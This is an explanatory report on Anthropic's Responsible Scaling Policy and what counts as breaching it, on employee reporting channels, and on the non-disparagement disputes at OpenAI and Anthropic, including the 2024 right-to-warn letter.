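# Noncompliance reporting channels and whistleblower protections for Anthropic employees

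## What Anthropic's scaling policy commits it to, and what counts as breaking it

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of models. Since September 2023 it has published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from those models, and it promises its staff a channel for reporting breaches of the policy. Employees who use that channel or take a concern outside the company rely partly on Anthropic's promises not to punish or silence them and partly on whistleblower laws, which forbid employers to punish certain reports. California passed such a law for AI companies, SB 53, in 2025. Whether these promises and laws would expose a breach that Anthropic wanted to hide depends first on what the company has committed to, because that determines what counts as a breach.

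Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. On 26 October it applied to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, explains the reasoning behind voluntary commitments such as the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). If one leading company adopts a safety practice, job candidates and customers start asking its rivals to do the same. Something like that happened with the RSP. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

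### From required safeguards to published reports

The first version took effect on 19 September 2023 and consisted mostly of if-then rules. Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level specified certain dangerous capabilities and the security and deployment measures that a model with those capabilities would need. Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms) and also every three months. If a test showed that a model was close to the next level and the measures for that level were not ready, training would stop until they were. Anthropic also stated in a footnote that danger from other companies' models would not make the same danger acceptable in its own.

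Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this structure under new names. When a model reached a "Capability Threshold", the company had to have "Required Safeguards" in place. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that could do this needed the ASL-3 standards, which protect against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 immediately, it had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights.

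Another footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to consider lowering the safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Williams and Freund conclude that this made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle, though many readers took the promise to pause as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, replaced most of this. In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. In the new policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one developer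 stops to install safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in mid-November. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans include keeping protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. Much of the rest requires Anthropic to publish documents. The main one is the Risk Report, which assesses how dangerous Anthropic's models are and whether their benefits justify the risk.

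An appendix holds the commitments that depend on competitors, and only two of them can force a delay:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has one.
- If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety measures, and again will delay as needed.

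If instead several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless, neither commitment applies. Anthropic then promises only to make a significant effort to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard that it could adopt at comparable cost, which does not necessarily involve delay.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the loss of the pause commitment but later warmed to the rewrite. They argue in part that the old rules penalized honesty, because declaring a threshold crossed would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing that penalty is a gain for anyone worried about concealment. But as they also point out, Anthropic now sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. A serious breach of version 2.2 would have meant running a dangerous model without its safeguards, whereas most breaches of version 3.4 would involve a missing or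 misleading document, or a failure to reach a conclusion that someone should have reached.

### Who decides

A designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), manages the policy day to day. The RSO oversees its implementation, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, receives reports of noncompliance, and makes judgment calls about what the policy means. An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken the policy may well be disagreeing with the RSO's interpretation, which is one reason the policy now also gives staff other people to report to.

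The chief executive and the RSO together give final approval to each Risk Report and decide what to develop or deploy in light of it. They then share the decision, the report and the internal feedback on it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees that elects a majority of the board. The board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve a Risk Report only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, meaning Anthropic argues that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

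The chief executive and the RSO initiate changes to the RSP. The board approves them "in consultation with" the LTBT, so the trustees can advise on changes but cannot block them. Since April 2026, the trustees have gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. How independent they will remain is disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

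### Dated duties, duties that wait for a finding, and goals

The current commitments differ a good deal in how easily an outsider, or even an employee, could tell that Anthropic had broken one.

Some of the commitments have deadlines. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It issued its first in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August, so the next is due by February 2027. Outsiders can easily check whether these reports appear on time. The board is also due quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, and a third party is supposed to review Anthropic's procedural compliance roughly once a year, but outsiders would have a harder time noticing if either were late or missed.

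Other duties begin only when Anthropic itself reaches a conclusion. A model that a company uses internally before release may be more dangerous than any model on sale. Anthropic therefore promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of "determining" that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks than every model it has already analysed publicly. This covers risks from misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and from automating research. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so the 30 days never start if Anthropic never makes it.

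The RSP has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and Anthropic can meet it by observing *or expecting* a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company told investors it had "made a determination" that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Zinner says both can be true. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had calculated from Anthropic's private August figures that progress was 1.97 times the baseline. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that.

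Reasonable people could have dated the crossing to July or November, so choosing November in good faith does not break the policy. The consequences of the crossing are also uncertain. The policy requires outside review when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this same threshold. The November finding concerned the company's overall rate of progress, and the policy leaves unclear whether such a finding makes any particular model highly capable. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

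Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that the RSP describes as "not hard commitments". One goal, listed in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic reported finishing on 6 October 2026. Another goal, a policy framework on the pace of AI development, is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Missing a target date would not break the RSP, but omitting the miss from the next Risk Report would, because Anthropic has promised to report unmet goals there.

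A few commitments fit none of these groups and apply all the time, such as maintaining the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic says it "will" maintain these protections, but it only "expects" them to keep working against attackers who adapt.

### Noncompliance, and changing the rules

*Noncompliance* here means Anthropic fails to do what the version of the RSP in force at the time says it will do. Going ahead on a marginal-risk argument without the approval of the board and the LTBT would be a clear example. *Quiet noncompliance* is noncompliance that the company knows of, or could know of, and does not disclose. The definition includes what the company could know of because a company can stay ignorant by not looking.

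Bad judgment alone does not breach the policy. If the chief executive and the RSO follow every step and conclude that a model's benefits justify its risks, they have complied, even if that conclusion turns out to be disastrously wrong.

Amending the policy is not noncompliance either, though the difference can be small. The ASL-3 security standard requires protection against model theft, including theft by employees. Until May 2025, the only insiders it excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly, skilled staff working for a foreign government. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard stopped covering the employees best placed to steal a model. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary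 access.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards that same month. Version 2.2 still described all the company's models as needing only ASL-2, so the activation came at most 17 days after the change. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) calls the change minor. In the policy's changelog, it reasons that the weapons threat at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, more likely through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. That may well be right, but the timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic could not have met the older standard, and nothing it has published settles whether it could.

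Either way, Anthropic amended the policy. If it had activated ASL-3 under the old wording without controls against those insiders, while claiming to comply, that would have been noncompliance, and quiet noncompliance if it told nobody. The same security gap can therefore be a breach or not, depending on whether the company changes the rule first. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish the new text before any change took effect, whereas version 3.4 allows it to publish on the day the change takes effect.

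Some of Anthropic's public promises are not part of the RSP. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026. Amodei describes the company's latest steps as voluntary measures that it hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, quietly ending the pause early would embarrass Anthropic but would not breach the current RSP.

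### Reporting a breach

An employee who suspects noncompliance can report it internally, to a manager, the RSO or a board member, or externally, to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public. An *anonymous* report hides the reporter's identity even from the recipient, while the recipient of a *confidential* report knows who sent it and promises not to reveal it. Anonymity is safer in principle, but in a small team the details of a report may be enough to identify its author.

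*Retaliation* is any punishment for making a report, from firing someone to leaving them out of meetings. A report is a *protected disclosure* if the law forbids an employer to retaliate for it.

Contracts can also stop people from speaking up. A *non-disparagement clause* forbids someone to criticise a company, so a former employee who says that Anthropic has grown careless might break one without revealing any secret. A *confidentiality clause* forbids someone to reveal certain information, such as the design of an unreleased model, even if it is flattering. Anthropic has limited its use of non-disparagement clauses where safety is concerned, but the best evidence that it has broken its scaling policy will often be confidential. Since July 2026 the company has guaranteed fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, where previously it shared them with all staff who had regular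 clearance. It points out that these readers can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much.

### Why breaking the policy is not in itself illegal

The RSP is Anthropic's statement of how it intends to behave. No legislature enacted it, no regulator enforces it as such, and Anthropic can change it without government approval, so breaking it is not in itself an offence. Anthropic also keeps the policy separate from its legal duties by using "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense rather than a statutory one and by addressing SB 53's requirements in other documents.

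A breach of the policy can still involve breaking the law. The same act might violate a duty under SB 53, or Anthropic might mislead investors or customers by claiming to have complied when it had not. But the statutory violation or the false claim would then be the illegal part, and an employee would need to know about that as well as the breach.

Many whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but a late or evasive Risk Report may not be illegal, so an employee who exposes one may not be protected. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing in AI, notes that Anthropic's internal channel covers suspected breaches of the RSP and leaves other violations of law to separate company policies, which were not public when the group wrote. An employee may therefore have to work out whether they have seen a breach of the RSP or of the law before they know where they can safely report it.

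## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 right-to-warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn about dangers even when no law has been broken. Most had worked at OpenAI. Less than three weeks earlier, the press had revealed how OpenAI kept former staff from criticising it.

### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

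OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity, which vested over time. Employees at technology companies generally assume that vested equity is theirs to keep. On 17 May 2024, the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. The software developer Willison (2024) reposted the article's central passage the same day.

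OpenAI's letter acknowledging an employee's resignation gave them 60 days to sign a "release of claims" if they wanted to keep their already vested units (OpenAI, 2024). A release of claims is normally just a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also prohibited "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to any third party that were reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. Former employees could discuss the terms only with their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and were liable if any of those people talked. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs.

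Former employees could still give information to government agencies, but they had to waive any money an agency might recover for them. Whistleblowers later reported OpenAI's agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

A second Vox article, on 22 May, described how OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, although the resignation letter gave 60 days. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". An employment lawyer Vox consulted called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

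One former employee consulted a lawyer and still refused to sign. OpenAI then told him he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional events where staff of a private company can sell their equity for cash. He would have kept his equity but had no practical way to sell it.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign. His vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. In a discussion that simeon_c started on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo estimated that this was at least 85% of his family's net worth. (The Anthropic researcher whose resignation Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered also gave up equity, but his had not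 yet vested.)

Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. By refusing to sign the exit agreement, he kept the right to say what he thought of the company. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, so he had no right to publish what he had seen there.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. But Vox found his signature on documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them selling it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month before. Altman may have signed the documents without reading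 them, so his signature does not prove that he lied. In a court declaration quoted by Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher now at Anthropic, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge of the company's practices and his involvement in them.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI soon told former employees it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity despite refusing to sign. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Kelsey Piper, who broke the story, thought some Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI were probably still bound because of this exception.

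Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, had signed the agreement. She doubted the company could undo it with an informal email, because its terms required both sides to sign any amendment. She also thought other things did more to keep people quiet. Almost anything an employee sees inside a company is confidential anyway, so in her view a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. Companies can also punish critics informally, for example by collaborating less with them or making life harder for their friends who still work there.

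The threat to block share sales lasted longer. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change, which is not a promise. According to the pseudonymous writer Gwern, as of July 2025 OpenAI still had the power to forbid sales and had not disavowed it.

### Who signed the letter, and what they argued

According to AIWI, Kokotajlo's public stand started the conversations that brought the signatories together. They published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) on 4 June 2024. Of the thirteen signatories, seven were former OpenAI employees and four were current ones. All four current employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who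 still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Nobody then at Anthropic signed. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

Nanda was the only current employee of any company to sign under his own name. He said he had nothing in particular to warn about at either employer and wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. Signing does not seem to have hurt his career, since AIWI reports that he still runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. But he had not accused his employer of anything, so his case is weak evidence about what a current employee would risk by making a specific accusation.

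The signatories point out that AI companies know far more than anyone else about what their systems can do, how well their protections work and how serious the risks are. In 2024 the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. This is hard to dispute, though a single employee often has only some of the information. Someone who runs a safety test may know that it went badly without knowing what colleagues did about it.

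The signatories also argue that the companies can't be relied on to volunteer such information, because the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They doubt that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" can change this. OpenAI had such a structure, a nonprofit board in charge of a for-profit business. That board fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days and most of its members resigned. The signatories do not mention Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it is also a bespoke structure, so the same doubt applies to it.

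That leaves employees and former employees to hold the companies to account, but the signatories say that broad confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone but the company itself. OpenAI's exit agreement supports this. It defined proprietary information to include forecasts, policies, operational procedures, staffing and "practices", and former staff needed the chief operating officer's written consent to disclose any of it. Former staff would have found it very hard to reveal that the company had cut a safety test short without disclosing one of its practices.

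The last premise is that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented members of the group for free, made the same point to the New York Times. Jacob Hilton, a signatory, applied it to voluntary safety policies. He praised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's RSP, as well drafted, but wrote that the public had no good way to tell whether the company was following it, and that an employee who saw OpenAI break one of its commitments would have nobody to turn to except OpenAI. An Anthropic employee who discovered a concealed breach of the RSP in 2024 would have had much the same problem.

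The signatories limit their argument to periods when there is no effective government oversight of AI companies. It is less clear now than in 2024 that such oversight is missing, since California has passed SB 53 and members of Congress have introduced bills that address the letter's concerns.

### The four principles

The letter's signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four things:

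1. **Criticism.** The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid "disparagement" or criticism over risk-related concerns. It also will not retaliate for such criticism by hindering "any vested economic benefit".
2. **An anonymous process.** It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators *and* to a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
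3. **Open criticism.** It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with any of those three or with the public, provided that they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. **Confidential information.** It will not retaliate against current or former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

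The signatories attach conditions to the fourth principle. People who report a concern should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Once a company has an adequate anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use it first. Until then, they should remain free to raise their concerns publicly.

The fourth principle rules out retaliation of any kind, but the first rules out only retaliation that affects vested benefits, so a company could honour it and still dismiss a critic.

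Saunders, one of the signatories, illustrates the principles with an imaginary company, AICorp, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. In one of his examples of bad conduct, AICorp fires an employee for a research paper that criticises the AI industry using only public information. In another, the employee is at fault because she uses AICorp's invitation to post frankly about safety work to attack her manager over something unrelated.

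### A lawful release that an employee thinks is dangerous

Suppose an employee tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and concludes that releasing it would be dangerous. The chief executive has seen the results, followed every step of the company's safety policy, and decided to go ahead with the release, which no law forbids.

A whistleblower law that covers only illegal conduct would not protect this employee, and a channel at Anthropic for reporting RSP breaches would not help much either.

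Under the letter's principles, the employee would need only a concern about risk. They could tell a journalist that they thought the release was dangerous, or resign and keep saying so, without losing vested equity. Publishing the test results would be harder to justify because they are confidential. The employee would first have to try the company's reporting process if it met the letter's standard for an adequate one. An internal hotline alone would not meet that standard, so if the company had nothing else, the employee could go to the public straight away.

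Suppose the employee does use the process, and the board takes the report seriously but lets the release proceed. The letter doesn't define when a process has "failed". The employee has to keep the results secret if it fails only when nobody gives the concern proper consideration, but may publish them if it fails whenever the danger remains. I would not expect many companies to accept the second reading, which lets anyone who loses the argument publish, but the letter does not rule it out. It also sets no time limit, and a board that took a month to respond would be no use if the release were a week away.

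### Objections

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protections in some form but thought the letter was a serious mistake. He argued that releasing confidential information from a leading AI company could be dangerous in itself, and that the signatories were in effect asking for safety staff to be free to do so at will. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they might publicise what they heard.

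The fourth principle has conditions, so "at will" overstates what it allows. The third principle protects trade secrets outright, and even under the fourth, employees are supposed to disclose no more than necessary and to try a private process first if an adequate one exists. A company could still reasonably worry about who decides what is necessary.

The letter is weaker on hazardous information, such as a working method for getting weapons instructions out of a model, because it contains only a general request to avoid unnecessary disclosure and no separate rule for such material. In most cases an employee could report the danger by showing the details to a regulator or an expert body, without publishing them. But that depends on the company having set up the reporting process, or on the employee finding a safe way to do so alone.

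Employees can also be wrong. Whistleblower laws commonly require a reasonable belief, whereas under the letter a concern need only be "risk-related". The signatories' main safeguard is the independent organisation, whose experts could tell an employee that they had misunderstood a result before anyone published it. If a company has not created a process, that check is missing too. Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, another signatory, said the aim was to get companies to create a process that people would actually use. The prospect of staff going public gives companies a reason to create one.

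Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with Achiam about trust. She wrote that colleagues asked for her ethical concerns before launches, knowing she might delay or stop the launches, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is encouraging for people who raise objections inside a company, but it does not settle Achiam's worry about people who take their objections outside.

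### How the companies responded

OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the four principles in its public response. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She also said employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline, according to the NZ Herald reprint. Google declined to comment. Askell said Anthropic also had an anonymous hotline, for concerns about RSP compliance. Such hotlines meet at most part of the second principle unless they also connect employees with regulators and an independent organisation.

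Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he was representing 15 former OpenAI employees and examining "every legal option", including a lawsuit. However, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after.

The letter's website lists no company that has adopted the principles, but some companies have acted on parts of them. OpenAI had already dropped most of its non-disparagement clauses before the letter appeared, as the first principle asks. The same principle would stop OpenAI from blocking a critic's share sales, since that would hinder a vested benefit. Anthropic has since restricted its own non-disparagement clauses where safety is concerned and published a policy for reporting breaches of the RSP. The fourth principle would forbid firing an employee for publishing confidential evidence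 of a danger after every internal route had failed, and a company could take both of Anthropic's steps without ruling that out.

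## Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements and the limit it now sets on them

Anthropic restricted its non-disparagement clauses after a dispute about them. About six weeks after OpenAI's exit papers became public, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign similar agreements. He relied on private information that he could not share. He said the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise it or tell anyone about the promise. He did not know of any threat like OpenAI's to take back vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

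Some Anthropic employees replied that they were under no such agreement, and a person who had left in June 2023 had not been offered one. But another commenter pointed out that current staff were in a poor position to know. People still working at OpenAI had not seen its non-disparagement terms, because the company presented them only when someone left.

### McCandlish's reply

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered in early July 2024. He was also the Responsible Scaling Officer at the time, so reports of noncompliance went to him by default. He posted from a new account, and another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed on Twitter that the comment was the company's official position. Mowshowitz, in *AI #72*, reprinted it. McCandlish made five main claims:

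- Anthropic had never tied a non-disparagement agreement to vested equity.
- It had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the US.
- It had come to see this routine use as conflicting with its mission, and since 1 June had been removing the terms from its standard agreements.
- Anyone who had signed was free to disclose that, and "we regret that some previous agreements were unclear on this point".
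- Anthropic would not enforce an old agreement against someone who wanted to raise safety concerns about the company.

If the date is right, Anthropic began revising its contracts two weeks after the OpenAI story broke and about a month before anyone publicly accused it, but it did so quietly. Commenters complained that Anthropic should have acknowledged the agreements in May, when many people were discussing OpenAI, instead of waiting until Habryka forced it to.

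### Whether the old agreements were "unclear"

Habryka thought the word "unclear" looked like a straightforward lie. The agreements he knew about had plainly forbidden people to mention the non-disparagement clause.

Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who had signed the right-to-warn letter a month earlier, supported him from experience. Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had worked at Anthropic for six months, left in mid-2022 and accepted a cash payment under a separation agreement. He later posted the wording, in which he and Anthropic each promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other and to keep the "terms and existence of this agreement" confidential, which seems clearly to have barred him from mentioning it.

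The agreement let him make disclosures protected by UK whistleblower law, report crimes to the police and report regulatory breaches to a regulator. It had no general exception for public statements about safety. It barred statements that were "disparaging" or "untrue", so even accurate criticism could have breached it.

In a second reply, McCandlish wrote that everyone who had signed a confidential non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic could now talk about having signed it, even if they had promised to keep it secret. He said Anthropic was not claiming that it had never offered such agreements, and that it would keep its own promises under them, for example where they were mutual. Habryka still wanted a plain statement that the company had used concealed agreements, and this reply came close to being one.

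McCandlish had called only some agreements unclear, so others could have been both clear and secret. Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about those. Even so, McCandlish's first comment misled readers about the most serious part of the allegation, and people who had seen the contracts had to correct it.

### The defence that such clauses are boilerplate

Several commenters thought the critics were making too much of standard paperwork. One, who ran a startup, had received severance templates from an investor's human resources team and from a law firm, and both contained a non-disparagement clause and a clause keeping the agreement itself confidential. The commenter said these clauses had ordinary business purposes. Dismissals are messy, and a former employee can tell their side in public while the company cannot easily answer without inviting a lawsuit. Confidentiality stops the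 next person from demanding the same payment. Anyone who would rather keep the right to complain can refuse to sign, usually giving up a few weeks' or months' pay, whereas OpenAI's staff stood to lose equity they had already earned.

This is a good explanation of how the clauses got into Anthropic's contracts, and it makes a deliberate plan to hide safety problems less likely. Nanda's experience partly fits it. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement to him and negotiate changes, which he considered unusual and ethical. He did not try to remove the non-disparagement clause, and later felt he had undervalued his freedom to speak. A critic of the company has since written that another employee objected to the clause and that Anthropic refused to drop it. If so, Anthropic had at least one chance to reconsider the clause and chose to keep it. The critic did not identify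 the employee, so the claim is hard to check.

A clause copied from a template silences people just as effectively as one written with bad intent, which weakens the defence. Habryka complained that Anthropic presents itself as a company that its own employees hold to account. Outsiders who rely on that will take a lack of criticism from former staff as a good sign, but it is worthless as evidence if a secret clause forbids such criticism.

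When Nanda signed the right-to-warn letter in June 2024, for example, he said he had nothing in particular to warn about, but he was under a contract that forbade him to disparage Anthropic or to reveal that he had promised not to. Once free of these terms, he wrote that he still had nothing very disparaging to say and would seriously consider going back in the right circumstances. His June statement was evidently sincere, but readers at the time could not have known that.

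A company could also protect its legitimate interests with narrower terms, such as asking a dismissed employee not to complain about the dismissal, or keeping the size of the payment secret without hiding the non-disparagement clause. Mowshowitz considered it reasonably normal to make severance pay conditional on non-disparagement, as long as people can disclose the agreement and safety is an exception. Nanda's agreement met neither condition. McCandlish himself relied little on the boilerplate defence, since he conceded that standard corporate practice was not good enough when the stakes were this high.

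### The clause on employee agreements

Three months later, Anthropic added a limit on these agreements to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024. McCandlish had cited no such commitment in July, when version 1.0 was still in force. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the same wording, so the February 2026 rewrite did not change the clause.

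Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms on current staff, former staff or job candidates "in a way that could impede or discourage them" from speaking publicly about safety concerns at the company. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer will not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

The promise covers a fairly broad list of people, including candidates who never took a job, but it omits contractors and consultants. Nanda's agreement called him "the Consultant", so read literally, the promise would not cover someone who signed the same agreement today. Anthropic would probably not insist on that reading, since it treated Nanda like any other former employee, but it could remove the doubt by adding contractors and consultants to the list. Anthropic separately promises not to restrict what outside reviewers of Risk Reports publish,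 apart from confidential information. They may publish concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

The words "in a way that" mean that Anthropic can still use non-disparagement clauses. It could pay a departing manager not to insult her former colleagues or disparage the company's products, provided she remained free to talk about safety. But "could impede or discourage" is a demanding test, because a clause can fail it without proof that it kept anyone quiet. A clause that formally allows safety criticism might also fail, for instance if the exception were so vague, and the penalty for misjudging it so large, that a sensible person would say nothing.

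The word "publicly" also matters because it means the RSP clause protects social media posts and newspaper interviews, whereas Nanda's agreement let him go to the authorities. The clause does not require people to report internally first, or for their concerns to be correct.

Anthropic does not define "safety concerns". The RSP deals with catastrophic risk, but this term is broader, so a former employee could reasonably claim that the clause covers lesser harms too. Anthropic could also read the term narrowly. In July 2024 Mowshowitz worried that the company would answer an annoying critic with "no that wasn't safety", and the later clause does not rule this out. Since the RSO interprets the policy, the company would be the first to decide whether a critic's complaint counted.

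The right to disclose a clause covers only its "existence", so people who have signed one can say so, but Anthropic could still ask them to keep the text or the payment confidential. Being able to disclose that the clause exists is enough to fix the worst feature of the old agreements, because a journalist can now ask former employees whether they have signed one and give their praise less weight if they have.

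Anthropic's clause covers less than the right-to-warn letter's first principle, which also asked companies not to punish critics by hindering vested economic benefits. The RSP separately promises to protect staff from retaliation when they report noncompliance through Anthropic's own process, but that promise does not mention people who criticise the company in public.

A former employee is much better protected if their own contract also contains the safety exception, because Anthropic can amend the RSP without their consent but not a signed contract.

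### Three former employees

Suppose three people leave Anthropic, each with a severance agreement that contains a non-disparagement clause and an ordinary confidentiality clause.

A former employee who tested models might post that Anthropic rushed the risk assessment of its latest release. This is clearly a safety concern about Anthropic, so under the RSP her non-disparagement clause cannot stop her from raising it, even if the company thinks she is being unfair. But if someone asks how she knows, and she answers that her team had four days for work that normally takes three weeks, she is describing the company's internal operations, which her confidentiality clause may well cover. She could limit herself to gaps that anyone can see in the published Risk Report, but if Anthropic replied that she was mistaken, she couldn't produce the schedule to support her claim.

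Another criticises the company's politics. Anthropic drew such criticism in October 2026, when an AI bill it had drafted leaked. AI safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that the draft was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

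A former employee who attacked the bill because it would leave dangerous models running would have a strong case that he was raising a safety concern. Anthropic could answer that he was disagreeing about legislation, and that the clause is about how the company handles its own models. If he attacked the company for backing the wrong party or for its views on tax, the clause would not protect him.

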